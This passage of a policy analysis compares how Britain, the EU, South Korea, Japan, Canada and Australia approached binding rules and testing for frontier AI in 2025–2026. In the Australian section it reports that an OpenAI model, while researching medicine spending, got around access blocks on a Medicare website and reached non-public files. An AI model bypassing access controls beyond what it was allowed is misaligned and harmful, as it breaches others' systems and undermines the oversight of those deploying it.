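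AISI also has a long record of its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. According to the White House's account of the 2025 technology deals, the Japanese and South Korean institutes were to focus on measurement and standards. The Australian and British institutes signed an agreement in May 2026 to cooperate on good testing practice and share research findings, according to AISI.

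None of the six could rely on a legal duty to test, so they differed much more in what they could do with a model than in their right to obtain one.

A small institute can borrow some of the tools it lacks. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and several other national institutes already use it. In June 2026 AISI released more of its research tools. A few engineers in Ottawa or Canberra could therefore repeat a British test without spending years designing it. They would still need the model, computers secure enough to hold it, and the skill to interpret the results.

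Governments could also ask one institute to test on behalf of several, which developers might welcome because they would deal with only one set of testers. The other governments would need people who can judge a test report, but far fewer who can produce one. Weak capacity is therefore a better reason for sharing testers than for making no demands of developers.

### How well capacity explains restraint

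Some governments probably did not demand unreleased models because they lacked the capacity to test them. Without anyone to test a model, an official has little reason to start a dispute over getting it, particularly if the company might respond by delaying a launch in that country.

Limited capacity is a poor explanation for the lack of other demands, because officials can read a safety policy or an account of an accident without a secure laboratory. If capacity were the main constraint, small countries should have required those documents first and left testing until they had hired more people, but they mostly required neither.

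Britain fits the explanation even less well. It had the strongest institute of the six, so it would have been the keenest to require pre-release testing if the explanation were right. Instead, its ministers focused on incident reports, which take the least technical skill to use, and Reynolds rejected the testing duty that AISI was best equipped to carry out.

### The case for relying on goodwill

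The strength of Britain's AISI may even have made ministers more reluctant to legislate, since a law could also put the institute's voluntary access at risk.

Some of what AISI receives would be difficult to obtain by law. A company that resented a testing law could hand over the public version of its model on the last permitted day and answer questions slowly. Parliament could require a version without safeguards and a minimum number of days for testing, but it couldn't easily compel the company's engineers to be helpful. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and joint research depends on both sides being willing.

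AISI evidently hasn't had to flatter developers to keep working with them. It published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, and six weeks later it was testing OpenAI's next model with the safeguards off. A company might be less forgiving of a legal order than of an embarrassing report. But a more serious weakness of relying on goodwill appeared that same September, when the White House asked companies to hold their models back. A company that wanted to help Britain then had to weigh that against a request from its own government.

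A law might also make it easier for a careful developer to cooperate. Suppose one company gives AISI two weeks to test a new model while its main rival gives two days. If the longer test delays the launch, the careful company loses sales. A rule giving testers ten days with every model would remove most of that disadvantage, although rivals not covered by the law could still launch sooner.

AISI can influence policy without any legal powers because it belongs to a government department and can warn ministers directly. Its directors did so in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and Burnham used their warning to argue for an international agreement. If they had instead warned him about a single dangerous model due for release the following week, he could have telephoned the company, but AISI's findings would have given him no legal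 power to stop the release.

### Separating the tester from the regulator

A possible compromise would leave testing to AISI and give another body the power to make and enforce rules. A developer could then show AISI a flaw without handing evidence to the regulator that might fine it. AISI's scientists could also continue their research without having to defend every finding in court.

A separate regulator would need reliable evidence about models, so it would have to use AISI's or hire its own testers. Good testers are scarce, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. Developers might also doubt that two parts of the same government would keep secrets from each other. Officials reportedly worried that AISI could lose its access if any new regulator were created, which suggests that a separate one would not reassure everybody.

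An agency can be separate from the regulator and still have compulsory access, as in British aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence, but it looks for the causes of crashes without assigning blame, and a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines. Parliament could similarly give AISI a right to test models while limiting what it passes on.

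If AISI found a minor flaw that the developer agreed to fix before launch, it would tell only the developer. If it found that a model could break into hospital networks, and the developer planned to release it anyway, AISI would have to tell the regulator, which could delay the release. Companies would probably still dislike the law, but they would know in advance which findings could lead to penalties, so they would have less reason to hide small problems from the testers.

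### Passing the law first

The factory inspectors whom Narayan praised in his October speech were appointed under a law, the Factory Act of 1833. Parliament fixed the weakness of its earlier factory laws by passing this better one, which set up an inspectorate.

An AI law could build capacity in the same way. Parliament could pass a testing duty that takes effect two years later and use the time to recruit. In the earlier bargaining example, a government with few testers had to be surer that labs would comply before it made a demand. With a delayed start, ministers could decide based on the staff they expected to have by then. The law could also charge developers for the tests, as Britain's medicines regulator charges drug companies for assessing their products.

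Alternatively, a government could require developers to pay for independent tests, as Illinois does. It would then need enough experts to judge the tests, but that is easier than running every test itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted providers, certified by the national accreditation service. A list of certified firms would make such a law more practical. The firms would still have a commercial reason to please the developers paying them, so officials would need to repeat some of the tests.

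Money and a starting date do not guarantee expertise. AISI was three years old and had outside help when it tested the Astra models on the Zero Energy network, and both models beat it on their first attempt. A new institute that copied the network would have a test the best models could already pass, and would need to design a replacement. Governments with few testers could start with incident reports and published safety policies, then add compulsory tests as they hired people who could run them.

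## Countries that passed binding rules and countries that did not

South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia all rely on American frontier AI, but they made different choices about regulating it. South Korea passed a law with fines, though when it took effect the government believed that its duties for frontier AI applied to no model in the world. Japan passed a law without fines, and Canada let a bill lapse. Australia dropped its plan for binding rules in December 2025, then announced a new plan for them eleven months later, after an OpenAI agent had got into a government website.

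### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so a company can't avoid it by keeping its servers and staff in California, as the lawyer Lee Su-kyung explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026).

Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce the risks of its frontier AI system during development and use, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) explains that these duties apply only if a system meets three conditions. Its training compute must be at least 10^26 FLOP, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must raise concerns about broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. Officials have to judge whether a system meets the last two conditions.

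Other duties apply to "high-impact" AI. CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists uses such as energy supply, drinking water, nuclear sites, hiring and student assessment. A system could be subject to both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Neither set applied to anybody at first. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports the government's view that no Korean service counted as high-impact and no model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions for frontier AI.

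Companies still had to tell users when they were dealing with AI, and to label realistic fake images, video and audio. Labels help the public, but officials can't use them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

A foreign company without an office in South Korea must also appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four tests. The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American guide for exporters.

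| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $662 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) |
| Average daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year | 1 million |
| Past conduct | A fine for ignoring a suspension or corrective order |

South Korea requires a contact address from companies whose AI revenue exceeds a threshold low enough to cover a fairly small start-up, although Mok expected the rule to affect only a few firms. It requires safety information from companies whose models exceed a compute threshold, which is so high that the government thought no model qualified.

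The representative submits any safety results due under Article 32 and can ask the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the foreign company is responsible.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,300, and a company that fails to appoint a representative pays a flat 20 million, whether it is a first or a third offence. The law firm Cooley says the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety. That power would worry a large developer much more than the fines. Article 32 scores at least eight out of ten on the firmness scale because it combines a legal duty, a defined class of companies, inspections and a fine, but the scale does not take the size of the fine into account.

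### What South Korea has enforced

The government began with a grace period of at least one year, during which it generally does not investigate or impose fines. The International Trade Administration's guide mentions exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Officials said they might extend the period, depending on international standards and the market.

By 7 August 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign AI company that had both appointed and registered a representative, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had applied, but the ministry wanted changes to its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished registering. Although the companies were more than six months late in naming a representative, the ministry planned only to meet them before the end of the year to ask about the delay and urge them to register.

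People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the companies already talked to the ministry regularly and didn't see registration as urgent. Some may also have been waiting for the rules to change, because lawmakers had proposed in May that companies should choose their own Korean subsidiary as representative. The law's wording may also have caused confusion. It refers to companies with no address or office in South Korea, but a ministry official said a company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service.

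Korean officials can be stricter with the same companies. In November the Fair Trade Commission told Apple, Google, OpenAI and China's Alibaba, among others, to appoint representatives by 21 January 2027 under a separate consumer law. Those that fail may face immediate investigation, as Lee Min-hyung reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (2026). The commission did this a year after Seoul promised Washington not to create unnecessary barriers for American digital companies, so fear of American complaints probably doesn't explain the science ministry's patience.

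No ruling seems to have brought a foreign frontier model under Article 32, but the government's January view soon became harder to defend. CSIS estimates that OpenAI and xAI had passed California's identical compute threshold by mid-2026. After OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", officials could hardly call the model's risks minor or its technology ordinary. If training it took more than 10^26 FLOP, as seems likely, the ministry would struggle to explain why the law did not apply.

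### Lobbying, and why South Korea legislated anyway

American technology companies lobbied mostly over the detailed rules. CCIA (2025), a trade group whose members include Google, told the ministry it had "serious concerns" about the draft decree. It objected to the transparency duties, the impact assessments and the way officials would decide which systems were high-impact, and asked for more precise definitions. The Washington think tank ITIF called the compute threshold blunt and said the law made companies file reports when it should have judged how their systems performed (ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025)).

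It is less clear what OpenAI and Google each asked for. According to ZDNet Korea, major foreign developers discussed the law with the government before it took effect and later joined talks on improving it. These talks let them object in private, so outsiders could not see which requests succeeded.

The ministry refused to suspend the duties. In December 2025 it kept the decree largely as drafted but promised flexible enforcement and a pause on fines, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). Lobbying may not have been the reason for this leniency. Officials could have added to the list of high-impact uses but deliberately chose not to, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The law they were promoting was also designed mainly to help the Korean AI industry grow.

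Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI, told reporters that the law had passed not because it was perfect but "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". This is a good reason to legislate early, because a government that already has an imperfect law can amend it after an accident instead of starting from the beginning.

South Korea's government worried about dependence on foreign AI, but dealt with it mainly through industrial policy. Ha Jung-woo, a senior presidential adviser on AI, warned in August that American export controls on the best models could return at any time, and said South Korea had to keep building its own (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister, rejected calls to slow AI down, arguing that a country still catching up cannot ease off the way a leading country can (Park,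 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'”*). He wanted South Korea to speed up AI development while keeping effective safeguards.

For 2027, South Korea's science ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to one (Park, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데*). At January's exchange rate, the safety budget is about $20 million, far less than Britain's AISI receives. South Korea passed its law without first building a strong testing body, which suggests that a government does not need one before it can legislate.

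### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's economy is about eleven times the size of South Korea's, so companies would lose much more by leaving. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models.

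The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its facilities from cyberattack. The threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, and European regulators, unlike South Korean ones, do not have to show that a model uses the most advanced technology.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta nevertheless stayed in Europe, and GovAI found no public releases withheld there in early 2026.

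The EU's powers to enforce its rules on AI models took effect in August 2026, as Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (2026). The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, nearly 15,000 times the largest South Korean fine. The powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short a time to show how companies will react to such a fine.

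The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Those duties mostly affect American companies, so the US government would surely have delayed them instead if the choice had been its own. This makes American pressure, which critics blamed for the delay, a less likely explanation.

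### One model under both laws

Engineers often estimate the computing used to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text in its training data). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is three times the European threshold and 30 percent of the South Korean one.

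| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model pass the compute threshold? | Yes | No |
| Must the developer notify officials? | Yes, within two weeks | Not under Article 32 |
| Must it assess and reduce serious risks? | Yes | Not under Article 32 |
| Can it argue that it should be exempt? | Yes, but it has to make the case | It doesn't need to |
| What else might apply? | Documentation and copyright duties | Labels, notices to users and a local representative |

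If users then discovered that the model could break into hospital networks, European officials would already be entitled to the developer's risk assessment. South Korean officials could order the company to suspend a dangerous service, but they could not use Article 32 to ask what it had known beforehand.

If the developer trains a successor with four times as much compute, the new model uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeds the South Korean threshold. The ministry would still have to decide that the model met the other two conditions before the safety duties applied.

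A compute threshold is easy to state but goes out of date. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may be able to do what only a larger one could do a year before. The European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but South Korea's three conditions do not allow this. Officials in both places also depend on developers to report training compute honestly, because the leading American companies rarely publish it.

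### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that requires businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then advise the companies involved. On market size alone, Japan should make the firmest demands of the five middle powers, because it has the largest economy.

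Ministers said Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI, and that many of its people were uneasy about the technology. They wanted Japan to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and preferred to handle the risks through existing laws and guidelines. These reasons fit a sincere belief in soft rules. Japan had taken the same approach in 2023, when it chaired the G7 and led the work on the voluntary Hiroshima code, so Trump's return did not cause it. But a government hoping for American investment or worried about its access to models could have given the same reasons.

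In January 2026, neither South Korea's binding law nor Japan's, which is usually called soft, forced any frontier developer to hand over safety results. The laws differ more in what each government could do next. South Korean officials could start demanding results by deciding that a model met the three conditions, while Japanese officials would first need parliament to approve a penalty.

### Canada's bill and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

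Canada tried to legislate earlier than the others. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have allowed fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for the worst offences, a larger share than the EU can demand over a general-purpose model. Ministers published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023 to fill the gap until the bill passed. Many of its signatories were Canadian, such as Cohere and the telephone company Telus.

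The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The immediate cause was a crisis in Trudeau's party, and President Trump had not yet taken office. The bill had already spent more than two years in Parliament, where critics complained that it left too many important definitions to later regulations.

Carney's government was in a trade dispute with Washington from the start, so American pressure is a more plausible reason why it did not revive the bill. But ministers gave an economic reason. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited.

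In February 2026 a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company to Ottawa. OpenAI promised to refer more such cases to the Canadian police and to set up a direct line to them.

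Ministers got that promise within weeks and without a law, which shows how much a government can get from a publicly embarrassed company. This kind of pressure works only after something terrible has happened and the public has found out. AISI's model tests would not have helped either, because the missing information concerned one user's conversations, not what the model could do. A law aimed at such cases would have to say when a company must report a customer to the police, which raises difficult privacy questions that a duty to report a model's accidents mostly avoids.

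### Australia's two reversals

Australia came close to binding rules in 2024. In January, the Australian Government said in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* that it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI and that frontier models might need specific obligations. In September, it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, according to the Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*.

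Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' chapter on safety, *Keep Australians safe*, relies instead on "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". Ministers said this was more flexible, used regulators' expertise and gave businesses certainty, and promised that they would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation. The chapter also mentions an agreement to develop a technology deal with the United States, but does not connect that deal with the decision to drop the guardrails.

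The policy lasted about seven months. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation to follow in early 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes this as a shift away from the December plan. At this stage the standards mostly covered data centres and copyright. They would make large data centres pay for new power supplies and would protect artists whose work companies wanted for training (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). Albanese said Australia must not hand control of its security to "foreign monopolies", but was still serious about attracting frontier AI investment, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

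In September, OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach that happened on 18 June. One of its models was researching public spending on medicines when it got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files, which contained no personal details. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken too long to report the breach, and OpenAI apologised, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

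On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and legal duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the duties, and most have a precedent elsewhere.

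| Proposed Australian duty | Similar rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety and security framework | California's S.B. 53 |
| Report incidents quickly | New York's RAISE Act; the EU |
| Allow independent evaluation | Illinois's S.B. 315; the Commission's power to test models |
| Manage serious risks | The EU; South Korea for models that meet its three conditions |
| Keep models secure during development and use | The EU |
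| Follow updated standards as technology changes | In part, the EU's code of practice, which officials can revise |

Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", which seems inconsistent with the laws in the table. Australia is safer as a follower, because adopting a rule that already exists elsewhere sets little precedent for developers to fear.

The November announcement was only a plan. The government had not defined which companies it would cover, set the penalties or given a date for this part of the legislation. A joint parliamentary committee was due to report on AI by 30 November, and ministers promised more consultation. Australia had also proposed binding rules in September 2024 but did not enact them.

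The two reversals also show that a government's stated reasons are a poor guide to which policy it will choose. In December 2025, Australian ministers said people had to trust AI before the country could benefit from it, and defended relying on existing law partly because it gave businesses certainty. Eleven months later, they presented binding duties as a way to build trust and attract investment. Ministers who want investment can therefore support either policy, depending on whether they think companies worry more about regulation or about losing the public's confidence.

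### The countries side by side

The table gives the approximate size of each economy in 2025. The ratings for dependence, testing capacity and trade exposure are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| | Economy | Domestic AI industry | Dependence on American models | Testing capacity | Exposure to US trade pressure | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
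| EU | $21 trillion | Mistral and smaller firms | High | Growing | High | Binding duties in force, with large fines |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | Several smaller developers | High | Small | High; pledged to invest $550 billion in America | Law without penalties |
| Britain | $4 trillion | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | High | Strongest | Moderate | Incident powers before Parliament; testing duty refused |
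| Canada | $2.3 trillion | Cohere | High | Small | Very high; sends most of its exports to America | Voluntary code; bill lapsed |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | Naver, Samsung and others; memory chips | Fairly high | Small | High; pledged to invest $350 billion in America | Binding duties, but no frontier model known to be covered |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | Very little at the frontier | High | New and small | Lower; buys more American goods than it sells to America | Binding duties announced, but no bill |

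Market size explains why the EU could act, but the five middle powers followed almost the opposite order from the one it would predict. Japan, with the largest economy, has no penalties, while South Korea and Australia, with the smallest, have passed or announced the broadest duties for frontier developers. A small market may still have influenced the contents of the Korean law, since a government that feared losing developers would have good reason to set a high threshold and low fines.

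Testing capacity is no better at explaining which countries passed binding rules. Britain has by far the best testers but refused to make testing compulsory, while Australia announced compulsory evaluation within a year of setting up its AI safety institute.

The fear of seeming protectionist should be strongest in a country whose law would apply only to foreign companies. South Korea is consistent with this explanation, because its law also covers its own developers. Australia is an exception, since its frontier duties would fall almost entirely on American companies and possibly a few Chinese ones. If Albanese worried about being accused of protectionism, it did not stop him from making the announcement.

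Exposure to American trade pressure fits the pattern somewhat better. Canada is the most exposed and did not replace its bill, while Australia is less exposed and announced the broadest new duties. South Korea fits less obviously, though its law gave American companies little to object to in the first year beyond requirements for labels and a local representative. Japan is weaker evidence because it had chosen voluntary rules long before the tariff threats of 2025.

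Most of these countries depend on foreign AI labs to a similar degree, so dependence cannot explain why some passed binding rules and others did not. It may well have made all of them more cautious, but comparing them cannot show this because their dependence hardly varies. Showing the effect would require comparing them with a middle power that has its own frontier models, and none exists.

### The limits of six cases

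If each of the five factors in the table could only be high or low, they would allow 32 combinations. The table covers only six places, so most combinations are missing, and several explanations can fit the same pattern equally well.

The results also change with small decisions about how to classify a country. If the Korean law is counted as soft because no frontier model is known to fall under it, no middle power is left as evidence for the idea that governments regulate more readily when the rules also bind their own developers.

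The countries also did not decide separately. South Korea's 10^26 FLOP threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, and Australian ministers could study laws that the EU and American states had already passed. If governments copy each other, six similar laws may all stem from one government's decision.

Reynolds said in December that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI, but South Korea had already passed one that covers foreign developers, though its strictest duties are untested. Australia, whose market is less than half the size of Britain's, had announced another. Neither example shows that such a law would work, or that developers would stay once a government began to enforce it.

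Changes within one country are more informative than differences between countries, because so much else stays the same. Australia's economy, alliances and reliance on American AI were nearly identical in December 2025 and November 2026. The most obvious change was the Medicare breach and OpenAI's delay in reporting it, which ministers gave as their reason for binding rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because Albanese had already moved towards binding standards in July, two months before OpenAI told the government about the breach. The Trump administration had also begun to require incident reports in October, which made a similar Australian rule less likely to offend Washington.

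Accidents do not always lead to broad laws. British ministers watched many of the same failures in 2026 but asked for narrower powers. The breach in Australia may have had more effect because it involved the government's own website and because the company responsible kept ministers waiting for three months.

South Korea may soon provide better evidence about access. Its grace period could end on 22 January 2027. The ministry could then begin investigations and would have to decide whether the newest American models meet its three conditions. If it decides they do, OpenAI and Google will have to choose between filing safety results with the South Korean government and giving up Korean customers.
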